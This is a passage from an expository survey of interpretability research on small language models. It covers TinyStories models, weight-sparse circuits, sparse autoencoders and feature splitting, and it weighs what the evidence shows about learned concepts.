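One could read these classes as the beginnings of concepts. People also learn some words from the words around them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of a reader who works out roughly what an unknown word in an article means from its context. Sahlgren (2008) makes the stronger claim that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, provided one accepts the assumptions of the distributional approach. On that view, a model with the right classes is missing nothing that belongs to language itself.

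Counts can also produce more than flat lists of similar words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied "is-a" relations, such as that a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. They took these relations from WordNet, a hand-made network of word meanings, and found that words closer together in it occur together more often. For a small tree of seven words, with "organism" at the top, they fitted this curve:

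strength of association = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

"Bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "flower", which gives association strengths of 0.57, 0.17 and 0.01. In the resulting table, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is positive for all seven words. The next eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 2.7, separates the plants from the animals. The two after that, with eigenvalues of 1.8 each, separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree". Nava and Wyart proved that any such tree produces this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, if association falls steadily with distance. They found the pattern in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, where it matched the prediction much better than when they shuffled the words.

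Nava and Wyart conclude that a tidy hierarchy in a model's vectors is weak evidence that the model reasons with the hierarchy. Earlier researchers had found that the direction for "animal" in Gemma is nearly at right angles to the one that turns a general animal into a bird. They argued that this arrangement is useful because it lets a model change the kind of animal while still representing an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same angles from their curve alone. Their theory covers word2vec but not the training of transformers, and they left out words with several meanings, which are common in ordinary text.

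The opposing reading is that the classes only summarise usage, and some of Harris's own arguments support it. He held that a structure does exist in the language, but that whether it exists in the speakers is a separate question that needs its own evidence, such as the new combinations they produce. He also denied that the structure of a language matches the structure of meaning one to one, since a person can have an idea or a feeling without being able to express it easily.

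*The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, holds that words occur in certain contexts because they have certain meanings, and that common patterns of use then enrich those meanings. A person who writes a story about a pond puts fish in it because fish live in water. The model is trained only on the resulting text, so it would learn the same table if the words had ended up together for any other reason.

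In the hand-worked corpus, the columns for "cat" and "dog" are identical, so "cat" is exactly as interchangeable with "dog" as with itself. By Harris's criteria, two items that always occur in identical environments are free variants of one word, like two pronunciations of "economics". In a larger corpus, sentences such as "the dog barked" would distinguish the two words, and the differences would appear in the rows of B and in Φ. But the interchangeability score depends only on the preceding token, and both words would still follow "the", so the score could miss these differences.

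"Happy" and "sad" are a harder case because they do belong in the same class. Both follow "was" and "very", so a model given only "Lily was very" should predict either. But the two words score as near equivalents, whereas someone who has the concept of happiness knows that it excludes sadness. The context statistic might separate them, since mentions of presents and parties should come before "happy" more often than before "sad", but the published lists don't include the context words for either.

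Interchangeability yields classes of tokens, the middle of the three levels described in the first section. The removal experiment gives evidence that the patterns affect predictions, but it removed each pattern as a whole, so it can't show that any single class matters. Like the OV tables, these statistics have entries only for single tokens, so they can't pass the test of independence from tokens. The results therefore fit the second reading better as a description of what the model has learned at this stage. They don't rule out that later training builds something more abstract on top of the classes. Pythia gradually drifts away from the three statistics, which shows at least that a larger model keeps changing after this stage.

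## One-layer models that write children's stories

The attention-only model that Im and colleagues trained on TinyStories still wrote poor stories when they stopped training it. Eldan and Li trained transformers with MLPs on the same dataset, and even their one-layer models can write several paragraphs of mostly grammatical English.

Eldan and Li wanted a corpus with the grammar and everyday facts of ordinary English but a small vocabulary and few topics. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two much larger models from OpenAI, for stories that a child of three or four could understand. A model that gets the same request many times tends to write the same story, so they added to each request a random verb, noun and adjective from their word list, and randomly chosen features such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates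 her room in an ancient house. Thunder shakes the house until the roof falls on the decorations.

### What one layer can write

The models have 1 million to about 80 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. To grade them, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which break off mid-sentence. Each model continued every opening ten times, and GPT-4 scored the results out of 10. The table gives average scores for models with vectors of length 1,024 and two general-purpose models. The scores for following instructions come from versions trained on stories that begin with instructions, such as a summary or a list of words to include.

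| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 | 6.09 |
| 2 layers | 8.22 | 8.52 | 6.68 | 8.04 |
| 4 layers | 8.32 | 8.93 | 7.04 | 8.34 |
| 12 layers | 8.43 | 8.98 | 7.05 | 8.18 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 | 9.31 |

A second layer improves grammar slightly, consistency by about one mark and instruction-following by about two. Width also matters. A 12-layer model with vectors of length 64 scored 6.19 for grammar and 4.75 for consistency, both lower than the wide one-layer model's scores.

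In one opening, a girl named Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and a park ranger notices that she is stuck. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters continued the story with "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy." GPT-4 gave this story 7 for consistency, but gave 4 to a two-layer model's story in which Lucy climbs back down the fallen ladder. A single score is therefore unreliable, although averages over hundreds of continuations should be steadier.

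Shorter prompts show more clearly what the one-layer model gets wrong:

| Situation | One layer, 21 million parameters | Eight layers, 28 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alice comes home tired, so she goes | to bed with a big smile on her face | straight to bed |
| Alice asks her mother whether cows can fly | "Yes!" | "No, sweetheart, cows can't fly." |
| Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack, reaches in again and takes | out the apple | out the carrot |
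| A girl named Jane asks Alice and Jack for their names | Jack says "I'm Jane." | Alice says "I'm Alice and this is Jack." |

The one-layer model answered some factual prompts correctly but none of the six that required keeping track of the story. A narrower model with eight layers had the opposite pattern. Eldan and Li conclude that knowing facts depends more on width and tracking the context depends more on depth.

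"Apple" and "Jane" are both words from the prompt, so copying heads could explain these two mistakes. To choose the carrot, the model has to take into account that the apple is no longer in the bag, but in a one-layer model the key for "apple" contains no information about what happened to the apple.

The models do more than repeat their corpus. Eldan and Li cut off 100 training stories after about 40% and had their models finish them. The new endings were usually very different from the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences never occur in the corpus. But the researchers could not rule out that the models fill familiar plots with new details.

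### Heads from one model, neurons from another

Eldan and Li also looked inside their models and reported "preliminary evidence" that the components have meaningful roles. Their findings about attention heads and about neurons come from different models.

| | Attention heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 layer, 16 heads, vectors of length 1,024 | 8 layers, 1 million parameters, vectors of length 64 |
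| Text examined | one paragraph | 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens |
| Method | plotting which tokens attend to which | listing the tokens with the highest activations |
| Ablation | none | none |

In a paragraph about Lucy and Tom looking for a banana in a park, several heads have each token attend to the token a fixed number of places back, and the distance varies by head. Three other heads depend on the words themselves. In one, "the" and "a" attend to "banana". In another, they attend to "park". In the third, most words attend to "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li call these three heads semantic and suggest that the model needs both kinds because the last few words are often enough to predict "the" or "and", but not to predict whether "banana" or "park" comes next.

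Calling the head "semantic" is generous, because the key for "banana", like the key for "apple", contains nothing about the banana's role in the story. If the head also copies what it attends to, it implements a skip-trigram, "banana … the banana". Eldan and Li noticed that the "the" before "park" also attends to "banana", although the model went on to write "park". One paragraph of text can't show whether the head favours fruit, small objects or nouns in general. A researcher could test this by replacing "banana" with other words, and could ablate the head to see whether the prediction changes.

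Eldan and Li highlighted the tokens that activated each neuron most strongly. In the second-to-last layer, the first neuron responded to pronouns that are the subject of a sentence, and the second responded to actions. The first neuron in the layer before that responded to adjectives. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so taking the first ones avoids cherry-picking. They also described the neuron with the largest activation in the model, which seems to respond when a story introduces its main character.

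This fourth neuron looks most like a concept, because introducing a character is an event in a story rather than a kind of word. But all five sentences published for it contain "named" followed by a name, as in "a girl named Amy" and "a little frog named Freddy". A neuron that responds to any name after "named" would produce the same list. Two kinds of sentence would distinguish these explanations: one that introduces the main character without "named", and one where the main character later meets "a boy named Tim". The evidence for the action neuron is similarly narrow, since four of its six sentences contain a form of "push".

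Listing a neuron's highest activations is also a weak way to apply the first two tests for a concept-like representation, because the list omits weaker activations, which may have a different cause, and cases that the neuron misses.

Eldan and Li contrast these neurons with two neurons from GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for which they found no apparent role. The contrast is weak evidence that small models are easier to interpret. The two GPT-2 XL neurons come from about a quarter of the way through its 48 layers, not from near the end. GPT-2 XL was also trained on web pages, so 20 children's stories may not contain whatever the two neurons respond to.

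### A more varied corpus

The phrase "a little girl named" occurs in 17% of the stories in TinyStories, which makes it hard to distinguish a neuron that responds to story characters from one that responds to a stock phrase. Finke and colleagues designed SimpleStories to be less repetitive.

The SimpleStories researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model, and asked for a particular theme (such as betrayal), topic (underwater adventures), style (noir) and narrative feature (a twist ending) in each story. They also specified the first word's initial letter and part of speech to vary the openings. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories is "took a deep breath", which occurs in 7% of the stories. Each story is labelled with what the researchers requested, which could help someone look for a representation of betrayal. The labels are imperfect, though. When GPT-4o-mini was asked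 to infer them from the text, it got the topic right 49% of the time and the style only about 15%.

To compare interpretability, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each corpus. Both models have a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of using the usual non-linear function. This lets researchers calculate from the weights how much a pair of tokens contributes to predicting a third, such as "three" and "little" to predicting "pigs". Finke and colleagues ignored attention, so the current token could combine only with itself. This gave them a table of about 10 million entries, each linking a current token to a next token, and they sorted the 10,000 most extreme entries into categories.

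In both models, many of these entries complete a word that the tokenizer split, such as "decor" followed by "ations". The TinyStories model has more entries for pairs of whole words. Its largest entry links the start of a story to "once". About 6% to 10% of its extreme entries involve stray characters, probably left by encoding errors in the corpus.

So repeated phrases and errors in the corpus leave traces in the weights. It is less clear that the SimpleStories model is easier to understand, since its two largest entries concern spelling, completing "anx" as "anxiety" and "ripp" as "rippled". Finke and colleagues say there is no good substitute yet for researchers' own judgment of how easy a model is to work with.

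They also trained probes to recover the story labels from models with 4 to 12 layers. As a check, they gave the largest model new random weights and repeated the analysis. The probes still reached about 40% of the accuracy they had with the trained model, so some of that accuracy comes from the words in the story rather than from anything the model learned.

### Is it only a collection of heuristics?

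Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they would learn from fully understanding the one-layer story model. Some expect that it has learned only word pairs, skip-trigrams and slightly more complicated rules, none of which requires a step of reasoning. A complete account would then be a long list of heuristics and might reveal little about a model such as GPT-4.

Counts of short word sequences predict much of what transformers write. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) built sets of rules from such counts and compared their predictions with those of transformers. The rules and the transformers had the same most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. This does not show that the transformers use the same rules, since almost any method would predict "time" after "once upon a". The transformers may also be doing something more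 interesting in the 21% of TinyStories cases where their predictions differ from the rules.

Others point out that the one-layer story model has an MLP, so the analysis of attention-only models does not apply to it. Its neurons can respond to combinations of tokens, such as "keep" together with "at". Large models, and perhaps human minds, may also be mostly collections of heuristics. On this view, a network learns an exact algorithm only when the task has one, as modular addition does.

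A heuristic also may or may not involve a concept. A link between the tokens "tired" and "bed" is a heuristic. "When a character is tired, expect the character to rest" is a heuristic too, but it requires more than a link between those two tokens.

Fully understanding one of these models would mean writing a readable program that makes the same predictions and is simpler than the model's weights. The program would probably contain many lookup tables. A first step would be to split the MLP's activations into interpretable features, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

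*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) gives an idea of how long such a program might be. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of general text and code. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 features and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. There were about 331 million connections, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

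Some of the largest connections are misleading. To finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But in the table that links current tokens directly to next tokens, the largest entry for "IN" is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and his co-authors call this interference, a side effect of thousands of tokens sharing a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. A researcher who relied on the largest entries would mistake this one for something the model had learned about language.

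Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01. But nearly half of the connections in a random sample improved predictions on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret. The researchers estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections, or around 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of original parameters. They suspect that a better set of units, perhaps one that divides tokens by language or part of speech, would give a shorter description.

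### Fewer parts or fewer connections

A smaller model has fewer parts to inspect, but each part may have more functions. A model that stores more features than it has neurons must represent them with overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make models easier to understand by removing connections instead of neurons (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

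Researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and kept only the largest weights after each training step, setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it while everything else was held at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

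One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model does this with two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Ablating the nodes in the task circuits severely damaged performance. Some, but not all, of the nodes in the quotation circuit kept a single meaning across the rest of the training text.

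Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text, so its estimate of nesting depth depends on the text's length. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close too many brackets, and that a very long list would make it close too few. The complete model made both mistakes, which is stronger evidence for their explanation than finding examples that fit it.

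OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that making a model sparser at a fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved the circuits and the predictions. The wider model has more neurons, with fewer connections each. The paper concludes that larger, sparser models can be both more capable and easier to interpret.

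This result shows that smaller models are not always easier to interpret. It does not show that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow, since those gain connections as well as neurons. Sparse models also require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

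A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the method with two-layer models trained on SimpleStories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and on a third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. But the method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after a sentence about a girl. This circuit was over 95% accurate and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she".

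A more realistic task was to choose "him" as the next word after "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". The examples used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could either match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have used the first name. The method often found a circuit that used the second name and failed when the genders matched. Drori attributes this to how the method extracts circuits and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

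Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights instead of doing this kind of circuit search. They set one weight to zero and collected the places where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places. For the program to pass, restoring the weight only where the program applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The program also had to apply to at most half of the text and keep working on new text.

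| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on SimpleStories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and corpus | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because those models have the same design and corpus but differ in sparsity. They suggest that the number of connections matters more than the number of neurons. One weight in the sparse story model matters mostly near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice", which form a recognisable class. Other programs were only lists of tokens, so passing this test does not show that a weight represents anything more abstract than particular tokens. Even in the sparse story model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable description for about nine in ten of the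 nonzero weights they sampled.

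## Features extracted from a one-layer model of general text

Single neurons can be as hard to describe as single weights, so Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for features, which may involve many neurons at once. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP, then trained a second network to split those neurons' activity into thousands of features.

The researchers trained this small transformer on a large corpus of 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes scientific papers, code and chat logs. They suspected that such long training would produce cleaner features, so a model trained on a small corpus might have messier ones. They chose a single layer partly because the MLP is then the last component before the logits, so each feature has a nearly linear effect on the prediction, which a researcher can calculate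 from the weights.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

One of the 512 neurons is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic neurons.

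One explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons in overlapping combinations. Sharing works because most features are absent from any given piece of text. Here is an invented example with two neurons and three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | 0 | 1 |
| Legal text | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to both French and legal text, although each feature has its own direction. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 3 and 4. Legal text with a strength of 5 would produce exactly these activations, but so would text that combines French with a strength of 3 and code with a strength of 4. If features are rarely active together, legal text is the better guess because it requires only one feature.

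*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another, which they explain with a one-neuron model. The model receives four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. The neuron can only be on or off. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

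| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A's token, for certain | one in three for each of the others | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.8 |
| A and B | one in two for each | one in two for C and D | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 |

If four kinds of text are equally likely, a model with only one neuron predicts better when that neuron responds to two of them, even if they are unrelated, because splitting the possibilities in half gives the most information. This isn't superposition, since there are no other neurons to combine with.

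The researchers had hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training transformers in which few neurons are active at once. Even when they allowed only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that this approach could not work for language models and turned to analysing an ordinary transformer after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

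A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input by way of a list of features, few of which are active at once. Here the input x is the list of 512 neuron activations for one token. The autoencoder works in two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

The matrix E, the encoder, turns the 512 activations into a strength for every feature, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The matrix D, the decoder, has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in the space of neurons. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding up the results gives x̂, an approximation of x. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce:

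loss = (squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards sparsity, with λ setting the balance. In the two-neuron example, "legal 5" and "French 3 plus code 4" both copy the activations perfectly, but their strengths add up to 5 and 7, so "legal" gets the smaller penalty. Every direction must have a length of 1, or the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

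Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion of these activation lists. Each autoencoder produces a set of features called a dictionary. The team made dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features but mostly analysed one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. Other methods are better at finding sparse descriptions, but the team worried that a stronger method might recover information that the transformer itself can't access. An autoencoder is only about as powerful as the MLP it analyses.

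The autoencoder never receives the transformer's predictions, so if a feature that is active on a certain kind of text also makes that kind of text more likely to follow, the autoencoder's design can't be the reason.

### Checking the Arabic-script feature

The researchers looked most closely at a feature that responds to Arabic script. To test it on millions of tokens, they automatically estimated how likely each piece of text was to be in Arabic script, based on its characters.

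Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so it is about 600 times as common there as in the corpus. The share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. Some of the apparent errors occur because the check does not count spaces and punctuation as Arabic, and others may be real errors in the transformer or the autoencoder. Strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the prediction.

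The feature is less reliable at detecting all Arabic text. It misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another Arabic feature is active. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually responds only to the second, while a separate feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the automatic check was 0.74. This figure reflects both specificity and sensitivity, because correlation falls if the feature is active on other text or misses Arabic text.

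The researchers tested the feature's effect in three ways:

- They calculated from the weights which next tokens the feature favours. Most tokens were clustered around zero, and a small separate group with high values consisted mainly of Arabic characters and parts of characters.
- They ablated the feature by subtracting it from the neurons' activations. In a short Arabic passage, the model then predicted the Arabic tokens less well and the full stop slightly better.
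- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed strength. Instead of continuing the list, the model produced Arabic script.

A researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed this Arabic script feature. A search of every neuron's 20 strongest examples found Arabic script only once, and that neuron's other examples were 18 pieces of English text and one of Cyrillic. The feature's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more for 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

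This is much better evidence than Eldan and Li had for their story neurons, because it covers weak activations as well as strong ones and includes ablation. It establishes that the model represents a script. The feature responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages that share an alphabet. The token alone usually reveals the script, so the feature could largely be a class of tokens. But the second half of a split character can also occur in other scripts, so there the feature has to use the preceding token as context. A feature for the Arabic language would be more abstract, and testing Arabic words written in Latin letters would be one way to look for it.

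Bricken and colleagues analysed three more features in similar detail and compared each with its closest match in a second transformer trained from a different seed.

| Feature | Correlation with the automatic check | Correlation with the match in the second transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (files encoded as letters, digits and two symbols) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

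The low figure for base64 seems to come mainly from the check, which also accepts hexadecimal numbers, even though those have their own feature. The check for DNA is too strict in places. For example, it rejects "TGG AGT" because it contains a space. The DNA feature is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins, and ablating it there makes the model worse at predicting the sequence. This is evidence that the feature represents more than a list of DNA-like tokens.

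### Is the typical feature interpretable?

The researchers say they picked these four features because they are easy to check. Nobody can write a simple test for a feature that responds to text about fantasy games, for example. To judge the rest of the 4,096, they first set aside 168 features that were never active in 100 million tokens and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

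Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, then scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn proposed interpretations and rated them for confidence, specificity, and fit with both the text that activated each unit and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The examples came from several ranges of activation strength, not just the highest, and Jermyn scored 412 of these ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

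The difference is large, but the scores come from one person who helped to write the paper. Blinding prevents deliberate favouritism, though features may have been recognisable from their sparser activity. The team also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each unit. Claude then used the explanation to judge whether the unit should make a given token more likely. Half the tokens were ones that the unit favours strongly, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure the typical feature is easier to explain than the typical neuron, but far from fully explained. (The researchers also analysed a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights, a control that bears on how much of this interpretability comes from training.)

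The features recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss. If removing the MLP raised the loss by 1.00, for example, replacing its activations with the autoencoder's copy would raise it by 0.21. A dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

These percentages probably make the features look better than they are. Removing the whole MLP damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison, and the researchers found that a transformer trained with a much smaller MLP could score similarly. The 79% figure is also not the share of the model that people understand, because it includes features that nobody can interpret and excludes everything that the attention heads and the direct path do.

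### Agreement between two seeds

The second transformer had the same design as the first and was trained on the same corpus. For each feature in the first transformer's dictionary, the researchers found the feature in the second's whose activity was most similar over 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. Training therefore produces similar features more reliably than similar neurons, as one would expect if features are the more natural units.

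Some matching features at first seem to have different effects. For example, each transformer has a feature that is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392". The two features' activity has a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the logits of all possible next tokens are negatively correlated. The only token that both features raise strongly is the full stop, which is the correct continuation. Their effects on other tokens look like interference from other features. When the researchers weighted each feature's effects by the tokens that came next in the corpus, features with similar activity usually had similar effects.

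Two transformers learned the "pone" feature because their shared corpus contains many citations of one publisher's journals. Agreement between seeds shows that a feature isn't an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the feature is a human concept, because a quirk of the corpus can produce the same agreement just as easily.

In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that many of its features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were very rarely active, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. Nanda could not work out what this direction meant, even though it appeared again with other seeds, so a feature can be reproducible without being interpretable.

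### A hundred features for "the"

The dictionaries contain features at different levels of abstraction:

| What the feature tracks | Examples |
|---|---|
| A token or a fixed sequence | the first letter of words such as "Pattern"; the "19" that follows "COVID-" |
| A class of tokens or contexts | Arabic script, DNA, base64, words in capitals, French |
| A token in one kind of context | "the" in mathematics; an opening angle bracket in HTML, the code of web pages |
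| Possibly an abstract category | Australia, Canada, Africa |

Features that respond to a token in one particular kind of context surprised the researchers most. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". The feature for "the" in mathematics makes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. A more specific feature for "the" in machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in texts on theories of gravity does the same for "spacetime".

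A person would more naturally describe these cases with two separate ideas, the word "the" and the topic, but a combined feature can improve the model's predictions. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the logit of every noun after "the", and another adds 3 to the logit of every physics term in a physics text. Together they add 6 to the logit of "spacetime" after "the" in a physics text. If adding 8 would give a better prediction, the model needs an extra 2 that applies only when both conditions hold, and two separate features can't supply it by addition. Elhage and colleagues' attention-only models had the same problem with "keep … at bay". An MLP can solve it with a unit that responds only to the combination.

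The autoencoder may also be partly responsible for the combined features. Its penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so it could learn a combined feature even if the transformer represents "the" and physics separately. Bricken and colleagues think the transformer itself uses combined features to some extent, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The features for places are the best candidates for the highest level. Each makes the names of places in its region more likely wherever the grammar allows a place name. A strong test would be to check whether the Australia feature also responds to a passage about kangaroos and the outback that never names the country. The researchers did not analyse any of the place features as thoroughly as the Arabic feature. The features they found for people were narrow. For example, a feature might respond to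 one person's name and predict the words that tend to follow it. They found nothing that clearly resembled the emotion neurons that other researchers had reported in a larger model of images and text.

Many of the remaining features concern format. In the smallest dictionary, four of them can together produce simple HTML. The first is active after an opening bracket and predicts a tag name. The second is active on the name and predicts the closing bracket, the third predicts a line break or spaces, and the fourth predicts another opening bracket. Each feature affects the next only through the token the model outputs, so the model can produce a well-formed sequence of tags without any feature that represents the whole page. In a larger dictionary, a similar chain of features reproduces "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a stock phrase from software licences that the model appears to have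 memorised.

Most of the features the paper describes therefore belong to the middle level or combine it with a particular token. These features show more than the attention-only tables could, because an MLP feature can respond to a whole context and has a measured effect on predictions. But the best-tested examples are an alphabet, a file format and a notation for DNA, which are all easy to recognize from their characters.

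### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature with a dictionary of 512 features, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384.

Two of the three features were easy to explain. One responds mainly to letters in base64 and the other mainly to digits. Both predict more base64, but the digit feature makes another digit less likely. The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token, so a digit that stands alone is followed by something else.

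The third feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than images or other data. It seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data. The feature is interpretable, but few people could recognise base64-encoded text by looking at it.

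Feature splitting also explains some odd features in small dictionaries. One of them responds whenever a word begins with "P" as its own token. An MLP seems unnecessary for this, since the direct path can already store what usually follows a given token. In larger dictionaries, this feature splits into many that respond to "P" in different contexts. The small dictionary apparently merged them because it had too few features to represent them separately.

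Features for technical writing both split and merged as the dictionaries grew, so the pattern is not a simple tree. The researchers suggested that there may be an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would find and that smaller dictionaries summarise. They also considered that some features might form a continuous range, in which case there would be no definite number of them.

### Is there one correct set?

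If a model had one correct set of features, a researcher could in principle list and count its concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a set that is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be divided into simpler ones. They used GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, both much larger than a one-layer transformer.

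One test of completeness was to move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A more accurate reconstruction of the model's activations meant that the smaller dictionary had been missing information, while a less accurate one meant that the added feature repeated information already there. Both happened often, so the larger dictionaries contained new features as well as finer versions of old ones.

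Leask and colleagues tested whether features are divisible by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts. The sparsity penalty explains why a large dictionary might contain such compounds. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one at a time. Leask and colleagues conclude that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to reveal one correct set of features, and that researchers should choose a size that suits their task.

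Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, also traces splitting to the method. Dorrell derived conditions that the features in an optimal dictionary must meet. One is that no feature is active only when another is active. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a feature for every "the" and a feature for "the" in physics text. Dorrell uses such conditions to explain why features split, even endlessly, without assuming that the language model has any corresponding structure.

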